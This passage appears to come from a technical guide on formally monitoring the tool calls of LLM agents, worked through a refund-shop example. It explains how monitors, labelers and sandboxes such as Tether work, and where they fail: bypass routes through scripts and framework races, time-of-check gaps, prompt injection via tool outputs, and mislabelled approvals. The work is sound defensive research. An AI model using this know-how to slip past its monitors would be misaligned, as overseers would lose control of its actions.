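Proposition 1 is about exact verdicts, which ContrAgent's live check only approximates. The check rewrites the remaining formula after every event and reports a violation when that formula simplifies to "false". Xiao and colleagues state that such a report is always correct but can come later than the first point at which no continuation of the run could satisfy the rule. The delay occurs when the remaining formula is unsatisfiable but the simplifier does not reduce it to "false".

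Suppose a single contract contains rule 2 and also forbids all receipts for an order once the customer has opted out of email. A customer opts out, and the agent then proposes a refund. After the refund, the remaining formula would both require and forbid a receipt. An exact monitor refuses the refund, but a rewriting monitor may keep both parts of the formula, find no explicit "false", and allow the refund. For such a contract, the rewriting monitor does not meet the condition in layer one that it correctly determine, before each call, whether the call would make a violation final.

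Splitting the contract in two would not help, because ContrAgent checks each contract separately. After the refund, each rule can still be satisfied on its own, but no continuation satisfies both. ContrAgent also tests a set of contracts for conflicts before use, by checking whether any trace satisfies all of them. This pair passes because a run without refunds satisfies both rules. A developer has to look for conflicts that arise only after certain events, which the exact automaton for the combined rules would reveal.

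### Deadlines and refusals to end

A monitor can partly enforce an obligation if it can block the agent from ending the run. The attempt to finish then becomes a controllable event, and "do not finish while a receipt is outstanding" is a safety property. Agent-C applies this check to the model's final answer. In MENTOR, the system by Anand and colleagues, the agent ends a run by calling a tool named `done`, and the monitor blocks that call while an obligation is open. The monitor also adds a reminder of the open obligations to the results of other calls.

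The monitor refuses `done` only up to a limit, because otherwise an agent that cannot meet an obligation would run until its budget is gone. In the experiments on the MANTRA benchmark, an agent could make at most 40 tool calls, and the monitor stopped refusing `done` after 25. On a second benchmark, SOP-Bench, the limits were 200 and 60. A run can also end in ways that no monitor controls, such as a crash or an exhausted budget. The monitor therefore guarantees only that the agent does not *choose* to finish with an open obligation before the limit.

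A rule can also set a deadline. Suppose one of the first three calls after a refund must be `send_receipt`. If neither of the first two is, the monitor refuses any other third call, so the agent cannot postpone the receipt indefinitely by doing other work. ContrAgent supports the strictest form, in which the required call must be the agent's next action. As soon as the refund goes through, it notifies the agent of this requirement and rejects any other action.

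A monitor can enforce a deadline only if it is counted in the agent's own calls, because the monitor then controls the step that would break the rule. A deadline in minutes is unenforceable because, as Basin and colleagues explain, the monitor cannot stop time from passing. A deadline in events has a similar flaw if results and customer messages count as events, because a message can then break the rule.

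A deadline counted in calls also does not force the agent to act, because an agent that stops right after the refund never reaches the third call. The shop therefore also needs the monitor to refuse to let the agent finish before it sends the receipt. With both measures, an agent that has refunded an order without sending a receipt can only call `send_receipt` or make no further progress until the session hits a limit.

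### When the environment has a say

So far, receipt(o) has been true at a call to `send_receipt`, which means a failed call counts as a receipt. This is the same mistake as accepting a request for approval without reading the answer. Anand and colleagues avoid it in their travel example, where only a confirmed booking fulfils the obligation to book. We can fix this by changing rule 2 to G(refund(o) → F sent(o)), where sent(o) is true only at a result in which the email service confirms delivery.

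The service may now fail after the refund. Whether the monitor should allow the refund depends on what it checks. It can check whether *some* compliant continuation exists, as Agent-C does. One exists here, because the service might work, so the monitor allows the refund. It can instead check whether the agent can *force* a compliant outcome whatever the environment does. The agent can't do that here, because the service might fail every time, so the monitor blocks the refund.

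The second question describes a game between the agent and its environment, and MENTOR builds such a game from the formulas. At some positions the agent chooses a call, and at others the environment chooses the result. Each position stores the part of the specification that the rest of the run still has to satisfy. Calls that break a rule lead to a losing position that nothing can leave, and `done` leads to the winning position only if no obligation is open. For an order with an approved refund, the agent's positions are:

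| Position | Agent's choice | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| approved, not yet paid | `done` | the run ends and complies |
| approved, not yet paid | `issue_refund` | the obligation opens |
| paid, no confirmed receipt | `done` | the run ends and violates rule 2 |
| paid, no confirmed receipt | `send_receipt` | the environment chooses: success closes the obligation, failure leaves it open |
| paid, receipt confirmed | `done` | the run ends and complies |

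A run in the state "paid, no confirmed receipt" can still end in compliance, but the agent can't guarantee it, because every attempt to get a confirmed receipt might fail. In the state "approved, not yet paid", the agent can guarantee compliance only by never paying. A monitor that required this guarantee would therefore block every refund, including approved ones.

In other cases the stricter check gives a better result. The shop described earlier sends receipts in advance and must follow each with a refund. Agent-C's check lets the agent send a receipt before the supervisor has decided, and if the supervisor then refuses, the agent can no longer comply. In the game, sending the receipt first is a losing move because the supervisor can refuse, so a monitor based on the game makes the agent get the supervisor's approval before sending it.

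MENTOR computes a *strategy template* rather than a fixed plan for the agent. The template marks two sets of tools at each position, unsafe and progressing. The monitor blocks unsafe tools, which violate a rule at once or make a later violation unavoidable. It recommends progressing tools, which bring the agent closer to fulfilling an open obligation. The agent may choose any tool that is not unsafe, so it decides when to deal with an obligation. The template covers only the choice of tool, and a separate solver checks the arguments. In the travel example, booking a flight counts as progress even when the agent asks for a business-class seat that the rules forbid, so the solver has to detect the violation.

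Anand and colleagues describe safety in two ways, which can give different verdicts on the same call. Their overview treats a call as safe if at least one compliant complete trace is still possible after it. The template comes from a game, which suggests a stronger standard, that the agent can still comply whatever the environment does. The travel example cannot meet the stronger standard, because an airline could reject every booking and leave the obligation unmet. A guarantee for such a system should state which standard the monitor checks and what it assumes about the environment.

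The two questions have the same answer for rule 1, because the agent can always comply by making no more calls. This is true of every safety property that only calls can violate, so layer one needs no assumption about the environment.

The shop has two reasonable options for the receipt. The first is to assume that the email service never fails three times in a row and let the agent retry. In ContrAgent, this would be the contract's assumption. If the service does fail three times in a row, the contract becomes IDLE. That correctly clears the agent of blame, but the customer still has no receipt.

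The other option is to give the rule an alternative that the environment cannot block. For instance, the monitor could keep its own list of refunds that need staff follow-up. The rule becomes G(refund(o) → F (sent(o) ∨ listed(o))), and the agent can ensure compliance as long as the list works. Anand and colleagues likewise require a specification to state any permitted alternative explicitly. This guarantee is weaker than a promised receipt, but it does not depend on the email service.

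### How to sort the rules

The following steps sort a rule into one of three classes: *enforceable*, *enforceable with a deadline*, or *detectable only*.

1. Mark each proposition in the rule as depending on a call, a result, a message, the clock or someone else's action.
2. Write down the ways in which a completed run can break the rule. For each, look for the first prefix that no continuation can repair.
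3. If every violation has such a prefix and it always ends in a call that the monitor can refuse, the rule is enforceable.
4. If the prefix exists but can end in any other event, look for an earlier call that the rule could restrict instead. If there is none, the rule is detectable only.
5. If some violations have no such prefix, the rule contains an obligation. Set a deadline in the agent's calls and have the monitor refuse to end the session while the obligation is open. If the deadline has to be in minutes, the rule is detectable only.
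6. For each obligation, ask whether the required action can fail. If it can, write the assumption or the alternative into the rule.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for all the rules combined, because two enforceable rules can still leave an agent without a compliant move.

Applied to the shop, the procedure gives these results:

| Rule | What breaks it | Class |
|---|---|---|
| No refund before approval | a refund call | enforceable |
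| No refund after the supervisor withdraws approval | a refund call | enforceable |
| After a refund, no other call until the agent calls for a receipt | another call | enforceable |
| One of the three calls after a refund is `send_receipt` | a third call of another kind, or the end of the run | enforceable with a deadline |
| The email service confirms a receipt within three calls of the refund | a failed result, or the end of the run | detectable only |
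| The customer has a receipt within ten minutes | the clock | detectable only |
| No lookup returns a full card number | a result | detectable only |

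## Check that the monitored actions account for the real effects

A monitor can apply every rule correctly and still miss a payment. Mediation is incomplete if the payment never reaches the monitor, and the action abstraction is insufficient if the payment arrives as an event that doesn't record the transfer of money. Mediation comes first because an event can only describe an action that the monitor receives.

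### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it asked a panel of experts how to make that safe. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed building on a *reference monitor*. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the reference monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three requirements:

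- The mechanism must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

In papers on agents, "complete mediation" means always invoking the monitor. Anderson allowed exemptions, but any program that skips the check becomes part of the security mechanism, so it too must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. Suppose the refund shop has an overnight job that pays customers for lost parcels without invoking the monitor. The shop can either route the job through the monitor or examine the job as carefully as it examines the monitor.

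The size of a reference monitor was already a problem in 1972. On one Honeywell computer, the hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the operating system worked on users' behalf with that check switched off. Treating the whole operating system as the reference monitor did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to test completely. Agent monitors have a similar weakness. Anyone can check the three-state automaton for rule 1 by hand, but the guarantee also depends on all of the much larger software that parses the calls, passes them to the automaton and runs the tools.

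### Routes that need no attacker

An action can bypass a tool-call monitor without anyone intending it. The simplest example is a reply to the customer, in which the refund agent can promise a refund that no supervisor approved or reveal another customer's address without calling a tool. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that can hold back an agent's changes to stored data and its messages to outside parties, but the monitor lets replies to the agent's own user through, and the paper treats harm done by text as out of scope. The shop could record replies in the trace by making the agent send each one through a `send_reply` tool, but the labeler would then have to judge free text.

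A call can also start a background process that outlasts the call. For example, a script may pay a customer an hour after `run_script` has returned, when the monitor has already recorded the result.

The framework that runs the agent may execute actions at times the developer does not expect. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether "pause", "reject", "cancel" and "timeout" in six open-source agent frameworks really stop an agent's actions. His test programs contain no language model, so each outcome depends only on the framework. He found these failures:

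- While one action waits for human approval, a parallel action in the same step goes ahead. This happened in all five frameworks that can pause before an action, among them LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK.
- After a pause, LangGraph restarts the interrupted step from the beginning and repeats actions that it had already completed.
- An action can take effect after the framework has reported that it was cancelled or timed out.

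With real models in control, an action got through during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This happened every time the model proposed the risky combination of parallel actions. On ordinary customer-service tasks from τ-bench, models made their changes one at a time, so the flaw had no effect.

A monitor that enforces rule 1 would refuse a refund that runs in parallel with the request for approval, because the trace contains no approval yet. Repeated and late actions are harder to handle. If the framework retries a step without passing it through the monitor again, the trace contains one refund but the customer receives two. After a timeout, the trace may show a refund as failed when it went through, so the agent tries again. The monitor should therefore check each execution rather than each proposal, and treat a timed-out payment as one that may have happened.

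Khan's remedy is to route every side effect through a gate outside the framework, which adds about one millisecond per write. He states that this works only under complete mediation, meaning that no side effect can bypass the gate. The operating system can force network traffic through it, but shared files, shared memory and messages between local processes need separate protection.

Other sessions and other agents can act on the same orders. If a supervisor approves a refund in one session and the customer returns in another, a monitor with a separate trace for each session blocks a legitimate refund, which is a safe error. But separate traces can also let the shop refund an order twice under a rule that allows one refund per order, because each session's trace contains only one refund and complies. The shop can avoid this by storing the state of each order's automaton in one place for all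 sessions. Where several agents work together, the record also has to show what caused each action. The monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) can take into account which model call produced a message, which exchange between agents led to an action, and which approvals that action depends on.

Starting from the harm is a more reliable way to check mediation than starting from the agent's list of tools. The shop should list every program and credential that can make the payment service pay, then confirm that each one's payments go through the monitor. That search would find the overnight job and the script, neither of which appears in a list of refund tools.

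### When the world changes after the check

Even a monitor that checks every call can approve one using outdated data, which security researchers call a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Rules that query the shop's database, as in the system of Kamath and colleagues, are vulnerable to it. If two sessions both read that order 17 has no refund yet, both pass the check and the shop pays the refund twice.

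Agents create such gaps themselves when they check something with one tool and act on it with another, since the model may take several seconds in between. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes rewriting the user's prompt, watching for risky pairs of tools, and merging such pairs into a single tool. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a combination of these measures reduced the share of executed runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 tasks. This modest gain comes with no guarantee, because a language model decides which pairs are risky.

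A merged tool removes the model's thinking time, but another program can still change the order after the tool checks it and before the tool pays. The tool can close this gap by checking and paying in one database transaction. Alternatively, the monitor can pass along the version number of the record it read, and the tool can refuse the payment if the number has changed. Both methods need support from the system that holds the data. An agent that clicks through other people's websites cannot get this support, and a page may change between its plan and its click. The survey reports that this race is common across ten open-source browser agents.

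### A soundness condition for events

Assume now that every action reaches the monitor. The event must also describe the action well enough. Four definitions make this exact:

- Eff(*a*, *s*) is the set of relevant effects that action *a* can have when the world is in state *s*, including delayed ones.
- α(*a*) is the event that the monitor records for *a*.
- Γ(*e*) is the set of effects that event *e* stands for.
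- An effect is relevant if it could contribute to the harm.

The abstraction is sound if, for every action *a* and every state *s*:

> Eff(*a*, *s*) ⊆ Γ(α(*a*))

Each action's event must represent every relevant effect the action can have. The event may also represent effects the action doesn't have, which can cause unnecessary refusals but won't cause the monitor to miss a payment.

α(ρ) denotes the trace that a real run ρ produces. If the labeler is correct and there is no specification gap, soundness implies that α(ρ) violates the specification whenever ρ is harmful. The proof of layer two requires this step.

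The labeler has to resolve uncertainty against the agent in both propositions of rule 1. It should make refund(*o*) true if an event *might* include a refund, but approved(*o*) true only if the event *certainly* includes an approval. Recording everything a script might have done is correct for refunds, but it could count an approval that never happened.

In formal methods, the corresponding relation between two systems is called simulation. An abstract system simulates a concrete one if it can match every step the concrete system takes and stay in a corresponding state. By induction, every concrete run has an abstract counterpart, so a safety property that holds for all abstract runs also holds for all concrete ones.

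If a controller of the concrete system has only abstract information, the relation has to be stricter. Liu (2017), in *Robust Abstractions for Control Synthesis*, shows why with an example in which two concrete states share one abstract state. Action *b* leads to the goal from one of them, and action *a* leads to it from the other. Each state has an action that works, which is enough for a common relation called alternating simulation, but a controller that knows only the abstract state cannot tell which action to choose. Liu therefore requires a single action whose possible results, from all the concrete states that share the abstract one, stay within what the abstract system predicts.

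The refund monitor has the same limit. If two scripts produce the same event in the same trace, the monitor must allow both or refuse both.

### A script recorded as one event

The agent might pass `run_script` a script that counts late parcels or one that sends a payment for order 17 to the payment service. In both cases, the monitor records "a script ran" and the labeler sets refund(17) to false.

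The condition holds for the counting script, because the script has no relevant effect. It fails for the payment script, because Eff contains a payment for order 17 and Γ("a script ran") contains none. The trace therefore complies with rule 1 even though the customer has the money. Withholding the script's output from the agent would not undo the payment.

The monitor could search the code for the address of the payment service, but a script can assemble an address from pieces, read it from a file or start another program. A search can catch scripts that contain the full address, but it cannot establish the condition for all scripts.

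### What each remedy costs

The simplest sound choice is to assume the worst case, that any call to `run_script` could do everything a script can do. Every call then counts as a possible refund of every order, so rule 1 blocks it unless a supervisor has approved refunds for all orders. In practice, the agent can't run any scripts, including the one that counts parcels.

The shop can replace `run_script` with narrower tools such as `count_late_parcels`, whose effects are fixed and easy to record. The monitor then refuses no harmless scripts, because the agent can no longer run scripts, but the agent also can't do any task that the shop did not anticipate. The rate of wrongly blocked calls does not measure this loss.

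The shop can keep the general tool and declare what it does. Shivakumar and colleagues do this, assuming that tools "perform only declared effects". This blocks very little work, but the guarantee doesn't hold if a declaration is false. An honest declaration for `run_script` would list everything that its credentials and network access allow. The shop can shorten the list by running scripts under an account that cannot reach the payment service and has only read access to the order database. It can then truthfully declare that the tool makes no payments, because no script the model writes can make one. Removing payment access blocks only those legitimate scripts that need to pay someone.

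*Sandboxing.* A monitor can also let the script run in isolation and observe what it tries to do. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, built such a system for agents that issue shell commands:

1. The command runs on a temporary copy of the file system, so the real files do not change.
2. A tracer records the command's requests to the operating system, and a proxy holds every outgoing network request.
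3. Software translates these records into eleven kinds of abstract action, such as reading, copying or uploading a file.
4. A policy engine checks the abstract actions. Tether keeps the file changes if the policy allows them and discards them otherwise. The proxy forwards or drops each network request as it comes.

The translation is designed to overestimate data flow. If a process reads one file and then writes another, Tether records a copy from the first to the second, even if the written text has nothing to do with the first file.

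Network requests are harder to undo than file changes. Once the proxy has forwarded an approved payment, the payment stands even if the script then does something forbidden and Tether discards the script's file changes. The proxy must also be able to read the request. Tether currently decrypts HTTPS only for the simulated services in its tests. Without decryption, the refund monitor could detect that a script contacted the payment service but not for which order, so it would have to treat the request as the most harmful one possible.

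Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a monitor that uses a language model to judge commands in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked | LinuxArena: attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
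| Tether | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 86.9% | 35.3% | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 82.4% | 14.7% | 98.6% | 1.7% |

Tether blocked all 344 attacks, including some that were hidden inside scripts and missed by Auto Mode. Of the 74 harmless runs it blocked, 50 had edited protected files without being asked, and the researchers consider those refusals correct. Another 17 had run broad searches with commands such as `grep`, which open secret files whether or not the agent uses their content.

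These figures cover only runs in which every action happened in the foreground and Tether could model it. The researchers also refined the policy on benchmark runs until it stopped blocking too many harmless ones, so a new environment may produce more false alarms. The figures leave out runs that require someone to judge the content, for example whether an edit to a permitted file is malicious. The researchers estimate that these make up 28.2% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena. Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involve background processes or databases. Tether can detect these operations, but for now it can only block them or ask the user. The shop's orders are in a database, so this restriction would stop many of the scripts that made `run_script` useful.

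Tether's theorems concern sequences of abstract actions. The translation from system calls to those actions has been tested but not proved correct, and Tether's designers call it the "semantic contract" on which the guarantees depend. Their tests found errors, such as a failure to track hard links, which give one file several names. After three rounds of fixes, an agent instructed to break through no longer succeeded. Anderson warned in 1972 that testers can reveal flaws, but if they find none, the security of the system is still unknown. Tether also depends on the operating system's kernel, which is far larger than the program Anderson thought too big to test.

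*AgentBouncer* (2026) blocks less work by refusing individual system calls while the rest of the tool continues. For example, a script that counts parcels and also tries to pay someone could still deliver its count. But a language model decides the cases that the preset rules don't cover, so the formal guarantee applies only to those rules. Refusing one call may also leave a script's work half done.

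### Why one run cannot show that nothing leaked

Shops also want a rule such as "no customer data leaks". No set of permitted traces expresses this rule exactly, even though it resembles a safety property with the leak as the bad event.

Suppose the secret is whether customer A owes the shop money, and the agent tells customer B that delivery takes either two or three days. An agent that always answers "two days" reveals nothing about A, so the rule must permit that answer whether or not A owes money. The same is true of an agent that always answers "three days", so the rule must permit all four combinations of secret and answer. An agent that answers "two days" if A owes money and "three days" otherwise therefore produces only permitted combinations, but anyone who knows how it behaves can tell from its answer to B whether A owes money.

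The leak is in the relation between runs. *Noninterference* states the requirement directly. Let T be the set of all runs the agent can produce. Then, for every pair of runs *t* and *t′* in T:

> if the public inputs of *t* and *t′* are equal, their public outputs are equal

Changing only the secret must not change anything an outsider can observe. For a language model that samples its answers, the comparison must be between output probabilities.

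In 2008 Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term *hyperproperty* for requirements of this kind. An ordinary trace property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if each of its traces belongs to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of *sets* of traces, and a system satisfies it if the set of all its traces is one of those sets. Showing that a system violates noninterference requires two runs, but a monitor observes only the current run. A tester can run the agent twice with different values for A's debt and compare the answers, but this covers only the cases tried.

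### What provenance tracking can enforce

A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that prevents many leaks but also blocks harmless messages. Provenance tracking labels data according to where they came from. In Tether's main example, an agent is allowed to upload a status report to an outside website. The agent then overwrites the report with a confidential inventory and issues the same upload command again. The file now carries the label "Sensitive", so Tether refuses the upload. The label follows the data through any number of intermediate files.

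Tether also labels the agent's context. Once the agent has read a confidential file, everything it writes counts as potentially confidential, since nobody can tell which parts of a model's output depend on which parts of its input. In the refund shop, a similar rule could say that after the agent reads customer *c*'s record, it sends nothing to anyone else:

G(read(*c*) → G ¬send_other(*c*))

Only a send call can violate this rule, so a monitor can enforce it. The rule blocks paraphrases as well as copies, and it would have blocked the coded delivery time. But after looking up customer A, the agent can't send customer B even a harmless answer, so the shop would need a separate session for each customer. The rule also requires labels on stored data, because otherwise the agent could write A's debt to a file that another session reads. Response times can also reveal information. Sistla and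 colleagues therefore state that a monitor of single runs cannot guarantee noninterference precisely.

A lighter method labels individual values. Xiao and colleagues use it for a different purpose, to keep outsiders' text from determining the target of a call. Their rule blocks a call with side effects if its target appeared in a tool's output but not in the user's message, and is not on the list of legitimate targets for the task. The rule would block, for example, an email to an address that an attacker had hidden in a calendar entry.

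One test applied the rule to published AgentDojo runs from 22 models, checking each recorded call before its recorded execution. The rule had no component to detect injected instructions, but it reduced the pooled attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3% and wrongly blocked 0.8% of useful work. For GPT-4o under the benchmark's main attack, the rate fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent completed one fewer harmless task than it did without the monitor.

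The design of the test probably favours the monitor. The list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, and a real shop would not have such solutions for its customers' requests. Each replay also ends at the first block and counts the attack as stopped, although a live agent might have tried another way. Two of the three researchers list an affiliation with Sponsio Labs, and their code derives from that company's open-source software, so an independent replication would be valuable. Xiao and colleagues also report a rate of 1.7% for rules learned from recorded attacks, but they measured it on the same attacks and describe it as a diagnostic.

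Of the missed attacks, 82% involved no malicious tool call, so better rules about tool calls would not have stopped them. Some of these attacks only distracted the agent from its task. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call whose arguments were all legitimate values, so the call did not violate the rule. Value matching also fails to track data that the model rewrites. A street address, for example, is hard to match once the model rewrites it as "the red house opposite the station."

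### Which claims survive unmodelled effects

What a guarantee is about mainly determines whether it still holds when there are effects that the monitor does not model. The table covers the case where the monitor works correctly but other programs and unrecorded effects may exist.

| Claim | Subject | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| No `issue_refund` call passes the monitor before the trace contains an approval | calls | yes |
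| In each session, at most one `issue_refund` call per order passes the monitor | calls | yes, even if the framework then executes that call twice |
| The shop never refunds an order without an approval | state | no, if a script or an overnight job can pay |
| The order has no earlier refund at the moment of payment | state | no, unless the tool checks again within the same transaction |
| No monitored message contains an exact copy of another customer's address | information | yes, but it permits a paraphrase |
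| Nobody learns anything about another customer's record | information | no |

Claims about calls remain true despite unmodelled effects, provided those effects do not alter the monitor, because the claims refer only to calls that passed the monitor. A claim about state also requires that nothing outside the record changes that state. The shop can often ensure this by moving the check to the payment service. If the service pays only when it receives a single-use approval for that exact order and amount, then scripts, repeated steps and the overnight job are all subject to the same check. This is close to Anderson's design, in which the monitor guards the resource against every program that might use it.

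Claims about information are harder to secure this way, because no single service controls everything an outsider can observe. The shop can limit which records the agent reads in a session and whom it can message. Within those limits, it can guarantee where labelled data went, but not that an answer reveals nothing about that data.

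## Measure the labeler

To check rule 1, the monitor needs to know whether a supervisor approved the refund, even if it sees every payment and where the money goes. The labeler determines whether that approval happened, and the automaton uses the label without checking it. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) proves that when its monitor reports a violation, nothing later in the run can undo it. The theorem assumes a perfect labeler, which assigns every relevant proposition and never a wrong one. Real labelers make mistakes, so a guarantee that depends on one needs to come with the labeler's error rate.

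### How a proposition gets its truth value

Agent monitors use four methods:

- *An exact test on a call.* For refund(17), the labeler needs only the tool's name and the order number. Such code rarely fails, but the same order may appear as "17" in one place and "#17" in another.
- *A keyword pattern.* The labeler searches a tool's name or its reply for a word such as "approve". This is cheap, but the pattern also matches "I can't approve this".
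- *A database query.* The system of Kamath and colleagues checks payment methods this way. The answer is as reliable as the record.
- *A language model that reads free text.* A model can interpret "go ahead with 17, but leave 18 for now", which defeats most keyword lists. But nobody can list in advance the sentences it will misread.

MENTOR combines the first and last methods. Its language model assigns each free-text result at most one label from a short list. Before the agent's first call, the same model turns the user's request into structured events that the rules can refer to.

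### Errors that break the guarantee and errors that block work

For rule 1 and order 17, the labeler can make four mistakes:

| Mistake | Effect |
|---|---|
| refund(17) is false, but the call pays the customer | the shop may pay without approval |
| approved(17) is true, but nobody approved | the shop may pay without approval |
| refund(17) is true, but the call pays nobody | the monitor may block a harmless call |
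| approved(17) is false, but the supervisor agreed | the monitor blocks a legitimate refund |

Only the first two errors break the guarantee, so layer two doesn't need the fully correct labeler that its list of conditions requires. A rule can be rewritten so that "not" appears only directly in front of propositions. Rule 1 already has this form, with the parts ¬refund(o) and approved(o). Under any of the five temporal operators, a true formula stays true when one of these parts becomes true at more events. If the labeler errs only by marking refunds too often and approvals too rarely, correcting its labels makes the parts true at more events. A trace that satisfies rule 1 as labelled therefore also satisfies it with the correct labels.

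For some propositions, neither direction of labeling error is safe. The shop has this problem when it combines rule 2 with the earlier ban on receipts after an email opt-out. Labeling a receipt as sent when it wasn't hides a breach of rule 2, and missing one that was sent can hide a breach of the ban. The shop can solve this by using two propositions, "certainly sent" for rule 2 and "possibly sent" for the ban.

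A single accuracy figure combines both directions of error. If a labeler is right 99% of the time, the remaining 1% may be all blocked refunds or all false approvals.

### Why a false approval lasts

Under rule 1, a single false approval moves the automaton to *approved*, where it stays. Every later refund for that order passes, and the monitor never checks the supervisor's reply again. A filter without memory would check each refund call separately, so one wrong acceptance would lead to only one bad payment. A missed approval does less damage than a false one because the automaton is still in *waiting* and the agent can ask again.

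The damage from a wrong label depends on how much one approval covers. Rule 1 limits the damage to one order, and an approval that expires after one use limits it to one payment. If a single approval covers the whole session, one wrong label disables the rule for the rest of the run.

Alamdari and colleagues describe a version of their monitor that restarts each rule after a final verdict, so that one labelling error does not determine the result for the rest of a log. This is useful for counting violations in an audit but does not work for rule 1 as written. The approval produces a final verdict, the reset returns the rule to *waiting*, and the monitor then flags the refund that the supervisor just approved.

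### How errors add up over a run

Suppose the labeler assigns 12 labels in a run and each has a 0.5% chance of being a false approval. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one is

> 1 − (1 − 0.005)¹² ≈ 5.8%

Labelling errors are often not independent, since one supervisor's unusual phrasing may cause the labeler to make repeated errors. But the probability of at least one error is never more than the sum of the individual error probabilities, so it is at most 12 × 0.5% = 6% however the errors are related. It could be as low as 0.5% if the errors always occurred together.

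Longer runs are more likely to contain a false approval. With 100 labels and independent errors, about 39% of runs contain one. To keep the chance at or below 1% for a 12-label run, whether or not the errors are independent, the shop needs a false-approval rate of about 0.08% per label.

These figures count runs in which the automaton wrongly reaches *approved*. The shop pays out only if the agent then proposes a refund, and an agent that has understood the supervisor's refusal might not propose one. But counting on that means relying on the model's good behaviour, which layer one did not require.

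The simplest improvement is to give the labeler fewer events to interpret. If fixed code first selects the results of `request_approval`, the labeler may have to interpret only two replies per run instead of 12 events, and the limit falls from 6% to 1%.

### How many tests are enough

A labeler that makes no errors in a test may still make them in use. If its true false-approval rate is *p*, it passes *n* independent tests without an error with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs enough cases that a labeler with a rate of 0.1% would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

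> 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

To support a claim that the labeler's error rate is at most 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995 tests without an error, or about 4,700 if the plan permits one error. A more typical test of 300 cases without an error supports only a claim of about 1%. Even an error rate of 0.1% per label allows false approvals in up to 1.2% of runs with 12 labels.

The correct label must be "not approved" in all 2,995 cases, because a labeler cannot make a false approval when the supervisor did approve. If nine in ten replies are approvals, a random sample of 2,995 replies contains only about 300 useful cases.

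The cases must also be representative, so the tester should draw them at random from the replies that the labeler will receive in use. Developers who write their own cases tend to produce clear refusals, whereas real supervisors write "fine by me once the parcel is back" or answer about a different order. The cases should also be independent, because a tester learns little more from 3,000 replies generated from 20 templates than from 20 replies. The correct labels should come from a source such as the supervisor's own record of the decision, rather than from a second reading of the same text. Nobody should have used the cases to adjust the labeler's prompt or keywords, and the labeler needs a new test whenever the model, prompt or reply format changes.

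The supervisors' replies also depend on whether the monitor was running when the shop collected them. When a monitor refuses a call and explains the refusal, it changes what the agent asks supervisors, which changes their answers. Even a perfect sample of these replies covers only ordinary traffic, not inputs that someone has chosen to cause an error.

The shop can bound the share of runs that contain a false approval by sampling whole runs. If 2,995 randomly chosen runs contain no false approval, the shop can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of all runs contain one, without assuming anything about how errors within a run are related. A labeler that reads only tool names doesn't need this test, because someone can check its answer for every tool once.

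### A correct engine with wrong labels

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Kekatos and colleagues, lets readers compare the reliability of the logic with that of the labels. The researchers replayed recorded runs from three benchmarks through MonPoly, an established monitor for a temporal logic that can also refer to data values and elapsed time. No agent ran during the study, so the results cover detection in logs, not prevention.

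They wrote five general rules, each requiring an earlier approval for one class of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a device or configuration. The labeler identified both the risky actions and the approvals by searching tool names for keywords.

| Recorded runs | Flagged by the rules |
|---|---|
| STAC, attacks built from a chain of seemingly harmless calls | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
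| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo, harmless runs of GPT-4o | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 71 of 301 (23.6%) |
| R-Judge, safe records | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

Most of the unsafe R-Judge records are harmful because of what their text says, and rules about the order of tool calls cannot capture that. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because banking agents are meant to make payments. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that these general rules can select runs for human review but should not block calls.

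Two other engines, VeriMon and DejaVu, flagged exactly the same 347 STAC chains as MonPoly. VeriMon is MonPoly's own formally verified kernel, so those two are not fully independent, but DejaVu comes from other developers and uses a different method. Together with the machine-checked proof behind VeriMon, this agreement is strong evidence that the engines evaluated the formulas correctly. However, all three read the same labelled log, so a wrong label would have caused the same error in all three.

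The labels were less reliable. The researchers classified 54 tool names by hand, without looking at the detection results, and the keyword labels matched theirs for 47. The keywords missed five of the 32 risk labels assigned by hand, and the monitor would miss those dangers too. When the researchers replaced the keyword labels for these tools with their own, leaving the rules and engine unchanged, detection of AgentDojo attacks rose from 70.1% to 79.9%, but the share of harmless runs flagged also rose, from 29.3% to 43.9%.

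The labeler's original list of approval words included "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also occurs in "Slack". The labeler therefore treated all 595 calls to `invite_user_to_slack` and `remove_user_from_slack` as approvals, and each call kept every rule from firing for the rest of its run. After the researchers corrected this and a similar mistake with "authorize", detection rose from 40.3% to 63.9% on the Slack tasks and from 61.6% to 70.2% overall.

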